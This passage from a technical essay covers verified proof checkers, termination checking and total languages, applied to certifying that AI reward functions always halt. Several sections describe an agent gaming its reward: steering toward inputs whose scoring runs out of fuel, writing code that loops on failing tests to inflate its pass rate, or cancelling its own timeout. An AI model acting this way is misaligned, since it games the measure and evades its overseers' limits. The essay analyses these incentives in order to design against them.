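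Harrison points out in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that, by Tarski's theorem, a logic with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences, so it cannot state its own soundness in full. T can state soundness for the sentences Tot(e), which is enough for the blanket guarantee, but a consistent T cannot prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why halting depends on the logic

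It is easy to prove that a checker for a logic like PA halts if it goes line by line through proofs that include every step. If every rule uses at most two earlier lines, the checker tries at most about 333 million pairs of lines for a 1,000-line proof. The length of the proof fixes the number of rounds of checking in advance, so IΣ1 can prove that this checker always halts.

Rocq and Lean use dependent type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. Types can contain values, so a function may accept only lists of length 4. If someone gives it a list of length 2 + 2, the checker has to evaluate 2 + 2 to see that the types match. Any program in the language could compute the length, so the checker may never finish if that program loops forever.

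A normalisation theorem states that the evaluation of every well-typed term ends. It can be used to prove that the checker halts, but it also implies that the logic is consistent:

1. Suppose that someone could prove a contradiction. There would then be a term of type False.
2. By normalisation, evaluating this term ends in a value. Evaluation doesn't change the type, so the value also has type False.
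3. Every value of such a type comes from one of the type's constructors, and False has no constructors.
4. So there is no such term.

This version of the argument assumes that the type theory has no added axioms. The steps from normalisation to consistency are elementary, so if T proved its own normalisation theorem, it would also prove Con(T). The theorem also implies the blanket guarantee that every function the checker accepts returns a value on every input.

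A checker that loops forever on a text never accepts it, so looping doesn't let bad certificates through. But an agent that waits for the checker's verdict will then wait forever, as it would if it ran a partial reward function on an input where that function doesn't halt.

### HOL Light

HOL Light, like HOL4, is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). All its theorems come from a kernel of about 400 lines in the programming language OCaml, and other code can create a theorem only by calling the kernel. In 2006 Harrison modelled most of this kernel inside HOL Light itself and proved two results:

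- HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. The proof uses ordinary HOL.
- Full HOL is consistent. The proof uses HOL with an extra axiom about large sets.

The axiom of infinity makes one of HOL's basic types infinite. Without it, a model can use a one-element set for that type and a two-element set for the truth values. Every function type built from these is then finite, and they all fit inside a single infinite set, which full HOL provides. With the axiom, a model has to contain the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL can't prove that any set is large enough to hold them all, so Harrison assumes that one exists. The assumption is modest, since ZF proves it. Fallenstein and Kumar assume an inaccessible cardinal, which is far larger.

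The result that needs no extra axiom does not cover certificates of totality, because HOL constructs the natural numbers from its infinite type. It is still useful for finding bugs. Harrison notes that almost all the implementation bugs in versions of HOL involved renaming variables, and that they lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, suppose a function takes a truth value x and returns a different variable, also named x, whose type is unspecified. If that type is then set to truth values, the two variables become identical, and the function returns its own input unless the kernel renames one of them. Harrison's proof covers the kernel's method for this renaming.

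The model leaves out the rules for defining new constants and types. It also doesn't establish that the OCaml code halts, because it represents each OCaml function by a mathematical function, which has a value on every input by definition. Harrison calls this distinction "somewhat academic", since all the functions involved do halt. Showing this for the renaming function takes a careful argument, though, because the function may call itself on a term of the same size. It halts because the newly chosen name prevents the same conflict from recurring.

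A bug in HOL Light might have allowed it to accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison argues that a bug nobody has noticed anywhere else is unlikely to appear in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover that has a similar logic but is unlikely to contain the same bug because its internal design is very different.

### HOL in HOL, and Candle

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the missing rules for definitions. They also used HOL4 to verify the actual code of a kernel based on HOL Light's but written in CakeML, a programming language formally defined in HOL4.

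The proof shows that if a kernel function runs in a good state on good arguments, it halts in a good state and produces good results. "Good" means meeting a list of exact conditions. For instance, a good theorem must be true in every model of the current definitions and axioms. One kernel function takes a term A and returns the theorem that A follows from A. If A is not a statement, it raises an error instead, so it halts either way.

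HOL can prove that the functions in a kernel for HOL always halt, because they only build and compare finite pieces of text. The result applies to each call to the kernel, but a program that searches for a proof can keep calling the kernel forever. A finished certificate contains a finite list of steps, so checking it takes finitely many calls.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish the soundness of HOL's rules from the consistency of the whole system. They call a rule sound if its conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true. HOL can prove that its own rules are sound, because the statement would hold even if there were no models. This soundness is weaker than claim 4, which also requires the axioms to be true. To prove that full HOL is consistent, they assume a universe of sets that satisfies Zermelo's axioms, including the axiom that an infinite set exists.

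They need no such assumption if they leave out the axiom of infinity. *HOL with Definitions* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2014) builds a suitable universe by using natural numbers to stand for sets. The members of each set are the positions of the 1s in the number's binary form, counted from 0 on the right. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it stands for the set containing 0 and 2, while 0 stands for the empty set. Every set in this universe is finite, so the universe can't serve as a model of full HOL.

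The 2014 paper also described plans for a complete prover in machine code, verified never to print a false theorem. Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented such a prover, Candle, in 2022. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and its proof in HOL4 covers everything from the meaning of HOL's statements to the machine code. The proof guarantees that every theorem Candle outputs is valid in HOL. Without a further assumption, it cannot establish that HOL is consistent, because HOL4 uses the same logic.

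### Milawa and proofs that a new checker adds no theorems

Jared Davis described the prover Milawa in his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only very small proof steps, then moves through a series of checkers that accept larger steps. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof that the new checker adds no theorems.

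To see what such a proof involves, suppose the old checker K₁ accepts every statement of the form "not A, or A" as an axiom. It also has a rule that derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". A new checker K₂ keeps the axiom and the rule but also allows a step from "A or B" directly to "B or A". One can translate each use of the new step into old ones:

1. Start with "A or B".
2. Add the axiom "not A, or A".
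3. Apply the old rule with A in place of C, which gives "B or A".

Let t be the program that translates a whole proof in this way. By induction on the length of the proof, T can show:

For every p and A, if K₂ accepts p as a proof of A, then K₁ accepts t(p) as a proof of A.

This sentence compares the results of two programs, and nothing in the argument requires A to be true. To prove that K₁ is sound, T would have to prove a different kind of sentence:

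For every p and A, if K₁ accepts p as a proof of A, then A.

This is the blanket guarantee, which T can't prove even when A ranges only over the sentences Tot(e). The sentence about K₂ implies only that K₂ is sound if K₁ is.

This gives an agent a way to improve its checker without moving to a weaker theory. It can repeat the process any number of times, and the later checkers can accept much shorter proofs. But the agent can't use the process to adopt stronger axioms. If T is consistent, a checker that accepts Con(T) as an axiom adds a theorem that T can't prove, so there can be no correct proof that it adds none.

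What must be assumed about T to justify the switch depends on the form of the proof. If t is primitive recursive, the sentence about K₂ states that every number passes a primitive recursive test. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves only true sentences of this kind, so it is enough that T is consistent. If the proof shows only that some K₁ proof exists, without giving a translation, T must be 1-consistent. For example, U (PA plus "PA is inconsistent") proves its own inconsistency, so by this weaker standard a system based on U could approve a new checker that accepts any text as a proof of anything.

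Milawa's first checker has to be proved sound in a theory stronger than Milawa's own logic. Magnus Myreen and Davis gave such a proof in HOL4 in 2014. According to Kumar and colleagues, it shows that the machine code running Milawa prints only theorems that are true under the semantics of Milawa's logic. That logic is weaker than HOL, so HOL4 can construct the required model without assuming an extra universe of sets.

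### MetaCoq

Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote MetaCoq, a checker for the proof assistant Coq, and verified it in Coq. (Coq is now called Rocq, and MetaCoq is called MetaRocq.) They proved that the checker accepts a term only if the formal typing rules allow it, and later that it accepts every term the rules allow. Their proof that it halts takes normalisation as an axiom.

MetaCoq's checker applies the rules of Coq, while the proof about the checker uses Coq plus the axiom that evaluation under those rules always ends (normalisation). If Coq is consistent, it can't prove this axiom. As long as normalisation holds, the proof shows that the checker handles the rules correctly.

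*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) mentions another gap that bears directly on totality. Rocq's guard checker decides whether a recursive definition is acceptable, roughly by checking that each recursive call has a smaller argument than the call before. MetaCoq represented the guard checker by axioms instead of verifying an implementation, and the guard checker has been a source of soundness bugs in the past. If it accepted a function defined by f(n) = f(n), that function could have any type as its output, including False, so anyone could use it to prove a contradiction. Carneiro also reported that MetaCoq could not yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacked some features the library uses.

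### Lean4Lean

Lean's official kernel is written in C++. Mario Carneiro wrote a second complete checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself. In Carneiro's tests, checking the mathematics library Mathlib and its dependencies took the C++ kernel about 45 minutes and Lean4Lean about 59.

A normalisation theorem is false for Lean, so it cannot be used even as an assumption. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a counterexample for theories of this kind, and Carneiro gives a version of it in a few lines of Lean. The typing rules allow the resulting term, but its evaluation never ends. A similar term can make the comparison of two ordinary numbers loop forever.

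Lean may still be consistent, since normalisation implies consistency but not the reverse. In 2019 Carneiro proved Lean's consistency by interpreting its types as sets. The proof assumes ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for each natural number n, and does not depend on whether evaluation halts. Lean 4 has since added features that the proof doesn't directly cover, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich deals with some of them.

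Carneiro makes Lean4Lean halt by giving it fuel, which lets its main functions call one another at most 1,000 levels deep. The checker reports an error if it reaches this limit. This makes the checker total without a normalisation theorem, but it may reject a valid proof that needs deeper evaluation. The limit is high enough for all of Mathlib. Lean's checker was already incomplete, because no procedure can decide in general whether a term satisfies Lean's typing rules.

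The verification of Lean4Lean is unfinished. While working on it, Carneiro found an error in his 2019 proof that a term can't have two essentially different types. The proof that the checker is correct needs some form of this result, though the consistency proof does not, so the 2024 paper lists it as a conjecture. A later version of the paper proves that parts of the kernel are correct and reports that the work exposed one soundness bug, which has been fixed. The largest remaining theoretical gap concerns inductive types, which include the natural numbers and lists. Lean4Lean can check definitions of these types, but the formal theory does not yet specify everything that a valid definition adds to the logic.

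At a workshop in January 2026, Carneiro reported that large parts of the Lean4Lean checker had been verified, but that there was still no formal proof that Lean's type theory is sound. Lean4Lean can also check its own source code. This is a useful test, but it establishes only the theorems stated in that code, which do not yet cover the whole checker.

### What people still have to trust

A proof about a checker's source code does not cover the software and hardware that run it. Harrison assumed that OCaml, its compiler, the operating system and the hardware were correct, although he knew of one problem with OCaml. It let programs change a string after creating it, so code outside the kernel could alter a name inside a finished theorem.

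A verified compiler removes much of this risk. A HOL4 proof shows that the machine code CakeML's compiler produces behaves as the source program does, except that the machine code may stop early if it runs out of memory. Candle is compiled with CakeML, so its users don't have to trust an unverified compiler to translate the source code correctly.

The same method would help with a reward function, because a certificate of Tot(e) usually concerns the source code, and a faulty compiler could turn a total program into one that loops. If a designer proves that a reward function written in CakeML is total, the compiler's theorem extends this result to the machine code. The agent would still have to handle runs that stop with a memory error instead of returning a score.

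Even with verified compilation, the processor must still behave according to the formal model of its instructions. The operating system must also load the right program and pass on its input and output unchanged. Harrison regards computers as reliable enough for most practical purposes. He mentions that stray particles can corrupt a computation, but that engineers have well-established methods for dealing with such errors. Finally, someone has to read the definitions in the main theorem and judge whether they express what the designer meant.

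HOL4 checked the verifications of Candle and Milawa. Its own implementation is unverified, so a bug in it could undermine those results. Kumar and colleagues answer that HOL4 can export its proofs for other programs to check, so nobody has to rely on HOL4 in particular. They also suggest having their kernel check its own correctness proof. As they acknowledge, a faulty kernel might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness, so this check would add confidence only alongside other evidence, such as code short enough for people to read.

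## Writing reward functions so that they always halt

A verified checker still needs a certificate to check, and one is easy to obtain if the designer writes the reward function in a total language. The compiler for such a language rejects any program that it can't show to halt. One example is P, a language for primitive recursive functions, but programming in it is laborious. Rocq, Agda, Lean and Dafny accept a much wider range of definitions.

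### Recursion on smaller parts of the input

As a recursive definition, the program S, which adds up a list of scores, looks like this:

S(empty list) = 0

S(x followed by rest) = x + S(rest)

Each call passes on a shorter piece of the list, and a list has finitely many entries, so the calls eventually end. This pattern is called structural recursion, and a compiler can recognise it from the code alone by checking that every recursive call uses a piece the function obtained by taking its input apart. If the programmer wrote the whole list in place of "rest" on the right, S would loop forever on any non-empty list, and the compiler would reject it.

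The piece passed to the next call may be several layers inside the original argument. For example, a function in the Rocq manual finds the remainder of a number on division by 2 by subtracting 2 at each call. But the same argument has to shrink every time, and the compiler can reject a function that halts if the programmer names the wrong argument as the shrinking one. Another example in the manual adds n and m by repeatedly subtracting 1 from m, but its declaration names n as the shrinking argument. Rocq reports an error because n stays the same, and accepts the function once the declaration names m.

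Flix's *Termination Checking* describes an annotation that requests a termination check for a single function. A designer could use it to certify a reward function without showing that the rest of the agent's program halts.

### A harmless function that needs a measure

Suppose a reward function gives one bonus point for every full ten points an agent has scored:

bonus(n) = 0 if n is less than 10

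bonus(n) = 1 + bonus(n − 10) otherwise

For a score of 34, the function calls itself on 24, 14 and 4, and returns 3. It always halts, but a purely structural check rejects it because the function gets n − 10 by subtraction instead of by taking n apart.

The programmer can prove that the function halts by using a ranking measure, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Here the measure is n. Lean's *Well Founded Recursion* uses the same method for division by repeated subtraction. Lean requires a proof that the measure falls at each recursive call, and the proof may use the conditions under which the call happens. For the bonus function, the programmer has to prove that n − 10 is less than n whenever n is at least 10, which is easy.

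Requiring this proof also exposes mistakes. If the programmer replaces 10 with a second input k, the function loops forever when k is 0, because n − 0 is still n. The programmer can't prove that n − k is always less than n, so Lean rejects the function until the programmer handles k = 0 separately.

Sometimes an automatic proof that a function halts fails only because of how the function is written. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* includes a function that counts down from n, subtracting 1 until n is 0. The automatic proof that n − 1 is less than n fails if the function checks for 0 with Lean's Boolean equality test, but succeeds if it uses the ordinary mathematical statement n = 0. Both versions return the same values.

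### Measures for loops and pairs

Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, uses measures for both loops and recursion. Dafny's *Termination* gives the example of a loop that counts i up to n, with the measure n − i. Dafny tries this measure if the programmer does not supply one. The measure may become negative as long as the loop then stops. For example, if a loop raises i from 0 in steps of 5 while i is below 11, its measure takes the values 11, 6, 1 and −4, and the loop stops at −4.

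A measure can also be a pair of numbers in dictionary order, which compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. This works for the Ackermann function:

A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))

The inner call keeps the first number and lowers the second. The outer call lowers the first number, so its second number can be arbitrarily large, and Dafny doesn't need a bound on it. The pair (x, y) corresponds to the ordinal ω·x + y, which falls at every call. With pairs as measures, the compiler accepts a function that IΣ1 cannot prove total.

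Nobody has found a measure for C, the Collatz program. Dafny's documentation uses almost the same loop to illustrate the annotation "decreases *", which makes Dafny skip the termination proof. According to Dafny's *Specifications*, programmers can put this annotation on loops and compiled methods, but not on functions. Any method that calls a method that might not terminate must also have the annotation, so a method's declaration shows whether it might run forever.

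### Size-change termination

Some functions halt even though no single argument shrinks at every call. Suppose two judges each supply a list of scores, and a reward function adds them alternately until the list whose turn it is has run out:

mix(empty list, second) = 0

mix(x followed by rest, second) = x + mix(second, rest)

The two lists swap places at each call, so the new first list may be longer than the old one, and neither a structural check nor dictionary order works. A programmer could supply the combined length of the lists as a measure, since it falls by one at each call.

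Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, in *The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination*, describe a method that accepts such functions without a measure from the programmer. A program halts if every infinite series of calls would make some value shrink infinitely often, because sizes such as the length of a list can't do that. The check works as follows:

1. For each call, draw arrows from the old arguments to the new ones. A strict arrow means that the value gets smaller, and a weak arrow means that it doesn't get larger. In mix, a strict arrow goes from first to second and a weak one from second to first.
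2. Join the arrows for two calls in a row. In mix, this gives a strict arrow from first to first and another from second to second.
3. Keep combining diagrams until no new ones appear. There are only finitely many possible diagrams, so this ends.
4. Find every diagram that leads from a function back to itself and doesn't change when combined with itself. Accept the program if each of them has a strict arrow from some argument to itself.

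For mix, only the diagram for two calls fits the description in step 4, and it has the required strict arrows. If the function swapped the lists without removing an entry, all the arrows would be weak. The check would then correctly reject the function, which would loop forever on two non-empty lists.

The method ignores the conditions under which calls happen, so it rejects a recursive function that counts i up to n by calling itself on i + 1 and n. The difference n − i shrinks with each call, but neither argument does. Lee and colleagues also proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Reward functions with a few arguments should cause little trouble, but the number of possible diagrams grows quickly with the number of arguments.

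An agent that relies on this check would like to prove that all programs passing it halt. IΣ1 is too weak to prove this. It can prove that the Ackermann program passes, so it could then prove the Ackermann program total, which it cannot do. *The strength of SCT soundness* (Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues, 2017) shows that, over a weak base theory, the guarantee is equivalent to the statement that no sequence of ordinals below ω^(ω^ω) decreases forever. This ordinal is below ε0, so PA can prove the guarantee. *The strength of the SCT criterion* (2016) notes that programs that pass the check compute exactly the multiply recursive functions. These are the functions that IΣ2 can prove total.

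### How current systems check termination, and how to skip the check

| System | Usual check | Ways to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | Structural recursion; other commands accept measures | Switch off the guard check |
| Agda | Structural recursion, with the size-change criterion | Mark a function TERMINATING |
| Lean | Structural recursion, then a measure | Mark a function partial or unsafe |
| Dafny | A measure, supplied or automatic | Write "decreases *" on a loop or method |

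Agda's termination criterion accepts strictly more programs than a search for a dictionary order would, according to its source documentation. Rocq's guard check is purely syntactic, and Coq's *Well-founded Recursion using Equations* describes it as "by nature limited and not complete". The list argument implies that every such check rejects some total programs.

Anyone who accepts a reward function because it compiled must make sure its author did not skip the termination check. In Lean, a function marked "partial" can loop when it runs. Lean's logic remains safe because the kernel treats the function as an unknown constant and never evaluates it. Lean also accepts some non-terminating functions without that label if their result type allows for a missing value. Agda's *Termination Checking* describes a stricter "safe" mode that forbids the TERMINATING label.

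An agent could instead ask for a separate certificate. *Termination Checking in Agda Core*, a thesis about a small version of Agda, develops checkers that produce explicit evidence that a function meets the termination criterion. The agent could then verify this evidence with its own checker, without trusting the compiler that produced it.

### Fuel

If no measure is available, a programmer can add one by giving the program fuel, as Carneiro did with Lean4Lean. Each step uses one unit, so the remaining fuel is a ranking measure. IΣ1 can then prove that the new program always halts, even if the original loops on every input.

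The disadvantage is that the program returns a default value when the fuel runs out. Suppose the score C returns is the number of steps the sequence takes to reach 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. With a budget of 100 steps, the program runs out of fuel when the sequence is at 53, and returns the default instead of 111. Testing only starting numbers below 27 would not reveal the problem, because none of them takes more than 23 steps.

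No fixed budget is large enough for every input, since a run that starts from 2ᵏ takes k steps. The budget can depend on the input, for example by allowing 1,000 steps for each binary digit of n, and the program will still be provably total. But a proof that this budget never runs out would prove the Collatz conjecture. An engineer who adds fuel to C knows that the new program will always return a value, but has no proof that it will always be the value C would have returned.

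### Choosing the default value

An agent that maximises its score will treat the default like any other score. Suppose it can choose 6, 25 or 27 as the input to C, with true scores of 8, 23 and 111. It should choose 27, but with a budget of 100 and a default of 0 it chooses 25, because the computation for 27 exceeds the budget and returns 0.

A default value of zero is attractive to an agent whose other options score below zero. If a chess program gets −1 for losing and 0 when its scoring function runs out of fuel, then in a lost position it would look for moves that lead to an evaluation too long to finish.

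Using the worst possible score as the default removes this incentive, because running out of fuel then never scores higher than any other result. However, the agent also avoids good outcomes that take a long time to evaluate, as it avoids 27 in the example. This default also requires scores to have a lower limit.

The function could instead return "no answer". This distinguishes a failure to evaluate from a low score, but an agent can't compare "no answer" with a number, so the designer has to decide what happens next. Excluding the action has almost the same effect as giving it the worst score. Asking a person may work if this is rarely needed. Running the function again with more fuel may produce the true score, but the designer has to limit the number of attempts, or the procedure may never halt.

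Ignoring missing scores when averaging is dangerous. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 10 or one worth −10, so its expected score is 0. If the function runs out of fuel on the bad outcome and the agent averages only the scores it has, the action appears to be worth 10. The agent would then favour actions whose bad consequences are hard to evaluate.

### Learned rewards and language-model judges

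Many language models learn from a reward model, a neural network that reads a piece of text and returns a score. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a network halts because it applies a fixed number of layers, each made up of additions, multiplications and other operations that take finite time. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, also halts if it does so a fixed number of times. IΣ1 can prove that such networks halt, however many parameters they have and however badly they score text.

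A language model can also act as a judge by writing out an assessment and then a score. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally stops when it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it will produce one, so operators stop it after a fixed number of tokens. This limit is a form of fuel, and the designer must choose a default for when the judge reaches the limit before giving a score. Developers sometimes make models reason for longer. Melo and colleagues describe a method that replaces the marker for the end of the model's reasoning with the word "Wait".

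A judge that works as an agent could keep calling tools and starting new replies forever, even if each reply is limited. A global limit on the judge's whole run prevents this. For example, a judge that may write at most 50 replies of at most 2,000 tokens each produces no more than 100,000 tokens, and it always halts if each tool call also has a time limit.

### Rewards that run the agent's code

When an agent learns to program, its reward often depends on how the code it writes performs on a set of tests. To always halt, a reward function that runs this code needs a timeout, which stops the code after, say, ten seconds.

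The agent must not be able to change the timeout. If the timer runs in the same process as the agent's code, the code may be able to cancel it or raise the limit. It is safer to run the code in a separate process, under a supervisor that the code cannot modify and that kills the process when time runs out. The supervisor must also kill any other processes the code has started, or the reward function may keep waiting for their output.

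If the score excludes tests that time out, a program can raise its score by looping forever on tests it can't pass. Suppose the reward is the share of completed tests that a program passes. A program that passes three of ten tests and fails the other seven scores 0.3. If it looped forever on those seven instead, the supervisor would stop those runs, only three tests would count as completed, and the score would rise to 1. Counting a timeout as a failed test keeps the score at 0.3.

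A limit in seconds also makes the reward depend on how busy the computer is. Code that takes about ten seconds may pass on one run and time out on the next. Limiting the number of instructions executed instead gives the same result each time. It also makes a certificate simpler, because T can prove that an interpreter with a fixed instruction limit halts. A certificate for a reward function with a timeout in seconds has to assume that the clock and the operating system work correctly.

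Requiring the agent to write its code in a total language would not remove the need for a time limit, because a total program can still take too long to finish.

### Halting as a design requirement

Melo, Máximo and colleagues want every AI system, not just its reward function, to halt by design, a proposal they first made in the 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a judge function that approves or rejects a system's output given the input, and they call a system aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They therefore propose building systems from components known to halt, with a counter or similar mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps.

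They claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, although checking alignment may be impractical. This is correct if the system and the judge both halt and every input is L bits long, because one can then run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to the judge. At a million inputs per second, this takes about 13 days for 40-bit inputs and about 38 billion years for 80-bit inputs, which hold only ten characters of text at 8 bits each.

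The claim that alignment can be decided for all systems that halt is false if inputs can have any length. For any program p that takes no input, consider a system that receives a number n, runs p for n steps, and gives a harmful output if p has halted by then and a harmless one otherwise. This system always halts, and it is aligned exactly when p never halts. A procedure that decided alignment for all systems that halt would therefore solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues did their calculation for inputs of fixed length, but they state their conclusion more generally.

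Another part of their proposal avoids the exhaustive search. While the system is running, a filter passes each output to the judge and replaces any rejected output with one that the judge is sure to approve. This works for inputs of any length if the system and the judge always halt. The filter still needs a good judge, which they regard as the main practical difficulty. When an agent acts repeatedly, a judge that sees one output at a time may also approve a series of steps that together cause harm.

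The 2025 paper also proposes giving the system a reason to stop, through the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that depends on the time t. They require the cost to keep rising and, after some time, to exceed every possible reward. They state that the system will then eventually halt, but these two conditions are not enough. Suppose that stopping at time t earns a reward of 1 − 1/t and costs 2 − 1/(2t). The cost always rises and is always greater than the reward. The utility is −1 − 1/(2t), which is −1.5 at time 1, −1.25 at time 2, and higher at every later time, so an agent always does better by waiting another step.

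The exponential penalty suggested for practical use does not have this flaw if rewards have fixed limits, because the penalty for one more step eventually exceeds anything the agent could gain by continuing. But it works only on an agent that predicts the penalty and acts on that prediction. A step counter that shuts the agent down works whatever the agent prefers, as long as the agent can't alter the counter.

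## What terminating languages can and cannot express

Every total language leaves out some total computable functions, by the list argument. One of these is always an ordinary interpreter for the language itself, which takes the text of any program in the language and an input, and returns the result.

### The missing interpreter

P, the small language for primitive recursive functions, has no interpreter for itself, and neither does a richer total language. Harper's *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* (2016), a textbook chapter, discusses System T, a language Gödel introduced in 1958. Like P, System T only has recursion that counts down by one, but its programs can take other programs as arguments and return them as results. This is enough to compute the Ackermann function, because a program can build A(m + 1, ·) by applying A(m, ·) repeatedly. System T can compute every function that PA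 can prove total.

System T can't contain its own interpreter for the same reason P can't. If it did, some program run on its own text would have to return one more than it returns. Jean-Yves Girard's System F, a stronger total language, contains an interpreter for System T but not for itself.

If an agent's successors write their reward functions in P, the component that runs those functions cannot itself be a program in P, although PA can prove that it always halts. P does contain an interpreter with a step limit, which takes a number m as an extra input and simulates at most m steps.

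### Brown and Palsberg's self-interpreter

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents an apparent counterexample: a self-interpreter for System F-omega, an extension of System F in which every well-typed program halts.

Their interpreter works on representations of programs rather than plain text. A procedure called a quoter turns each program into a representation, and the interpreter turns the representation back into the program. Ding and Zhang (2024) list two conditions on the quoter in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*. The representation must be in normal form, meaning that it can't be evaluated further, and different programs must have different representations. Érdi (2015) points out in slides on *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* that the quoter can't be a function in the language. Such a function can't distinguish 2 + 2 from 4,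 for instance, but the two have different representations.

The representations also have types, which blocks the list argument. That argument runs a program on its own text, so the text has to be both a program and an input. In Brown and Palsberg's system, the representation of a program from numbers to numbers has a special type for representations of such programs. It isn't a number, so the type checker rejects it as input to the program.

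Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, noticed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs can meet the same conditions. One way is to represent each program as a pair, with a number that encodes its text first and the program itself, already evaluated to normal form, second. The number ensures that different programs have different representations, and the "interpreter" returns the second half of the pair. Bauer says that he abused the definition, and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has good structural properties that his lacks. He asks for a better definition that captures those properties. He also confirmed that no self-interpreter is possible if programs are represented by plain numbers.

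Some of the confusion comes from the word "interpreter". *Efficient self-interpretation in lambda calculus* (Mogensen, 1992) distinguishes a self-interpreter, which turns the representation of a program into something equal to the program, from a self-reducer, which turns it into the representation of the program's normal form. A self-reducer has to evaluate the program, whereas a self-interpreter can return a program for the language to evaluate.

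Ding and Zhang consider an interpreter closer to the ones programmers use. It accepts any text, checks the types itself, and returns either the text of the result or an error. They argue that F-omega cannot contain both such an interpreter and a function that joins the text of a program to the text of an input. In outline, a program q could take a text x, interpret "x applied to x", and add 1 to the result if it is a number, or return 0 otherwise. Given its own text, q would again have to return one more than it returns. Typing does not prevent this, because every text has the same type, whatever program it contains.

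An agent that receives reward functions as text is in the situation Ding and Zhang describe. Brown and Palsberg's result doesn't give the agent an interpreter in its own total language, because something outside the language would still have to check each text and turn it into a typed representation.

### Blum's size theorem

A total language may also need a much longer program than a general language does for the same function. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that the difference can be arbitrarily large. The theorem covers any total language L that can express functions on the natural numbers, and any computable blow-up, such as 2^(2ⁿ). As Harper (2016) states it in *System PCF of Recursive Functions*, some total function has a program in L, but its shortest program in L is longer than its shortest program in a general language by at least that blow-up.

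The following proof assumes that L can express finite tables, and that the blow-up b(n) never decreases as n grows. By the recursion theorem, a program can use its own text, so there is a general program e that works like this on input x:

1. e measures its own length, ℓ, and computes b(ℓ).
2. It lists all the programs in L that are at most b(ℓ) characters long. There are finitely many, say q₀ to qₘ₋₁.
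3. If x is less than m, e runs qₓ on x and returns the result plus one.
4. Otherwise it returns 0.

Every program in L halts on every input, so e does too. It differs from each qᵢ on input i, so no program in L with b(ℓ) characters or fewer computes the same function. L contains a longer program for this function, because the function is 0 from m onwards and a table can hold the other values. If the blow-up is a factor of a million and e has 10,000 characters, every program for this function in L has more than 10 billion characters.

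Harper explains the result by saying that a total language builds the proof of termination into the code, while a general language leaves it to the programmer. Keeping the proof separate sometimes helps. If L is P and b is primitive recursive, PA can prove e total by a short argument, since it proves that every program in P halts. An agent that accepts certificates in PA could therefore use e instead of the enormous table.

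But certified programs have the same problem if the certificates count towards their length. A program together with its certificate in a 1-consistent theory T is effectively a program in another total language, so Blum's theorem applies to these pairs and gives a program e. T proves that e is total, because a proof in T can check the finitely many runs one by one. However, the certificate must be extremely long, because otherwise e and its certificate would be one of the short pairs that e was built to differ from.

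The theorem only guarantees that bad cases exist. Harper grants in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) that someone could always argue they never arise in practice, but answers that some natural functions are awkward to write in System T. His example is the greatest common divisor. A general program can repeatedly subtract the smaller number from the larger:

(48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) → (12, 6) → (6, 6)

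The answer is 6. The recursion halts because the sum of the two numbers keeps falling, but System T requires a value that falls by exactly one each time, and the sum doesn't. A programmer can add a counter that does, starting at 48 + 18 = 66. This makes the program slower and more complicated, but only slightly longer. The example is evidence that System T is inconvenient, but not that ordinary functions have anything like Blum's blow-up.

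### How few functions are lost

Suppose that a program e takes at most b(x) steps on every input x, and that T, a theory containing IΣ1, proves some program for b total. A new program can compute b(x), simulate e for that many steps, and return e's output, or 0 if e hasn't halted. T proves that this program is total, and it computes the same function as e because e always halts within b(x) steps. The bound has to be correct, but T doesn't have to prove that it is.

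If b is primitive recursive, the new program can be written in P. For example, suppose that e takes at most 2ⁿ steps on input n. Computing the bound takes one recursion:

pow(0) = 1

pow(m + 1) = pow(m) + pow(m)

The simulation takes another. A machine's whole memory and its position in the program can be encoded as one number, its state. Let start(n) be the state at the beginning of a run on n, and let step(c) be the state that follows c, or c itself if the machine has halted. Then:

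state(0, n) = start(n)

state(m + 1, n) = step(state(m, n))

The new program returns the output recorded in state(pow(n), n). Both start and step only rearrange finite amounts of data, so they have programs in P too.

The Collatz program C illustrates this, with each halving or tripling counted as one step. The state is the current number and the number of steps so far. For a starting number of 3, the budget is 2³ = 8, and the states are (3, 0), (10, 1), (5, 2), (16, 3), (8, 4), (4, 5), (2, 6), (1, 7) and (1, 7) again, so the program returns 7. For 27, C needs 111 steps and the budget is 2²⁷, or about 134 million. If every starting number n reaches 1 within 2ⁿ steps, this program in P computes the same function as C.

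The program above wastes time by using its whole budget on every input. Starting from 60, C needs only 19 steps, but the program runs 2⁶⁰ rounds, which would take more than 36 years at a billion rounds per second. Total languages such as Agda avoid this by allowing a loop with a fixed budget to stop early.

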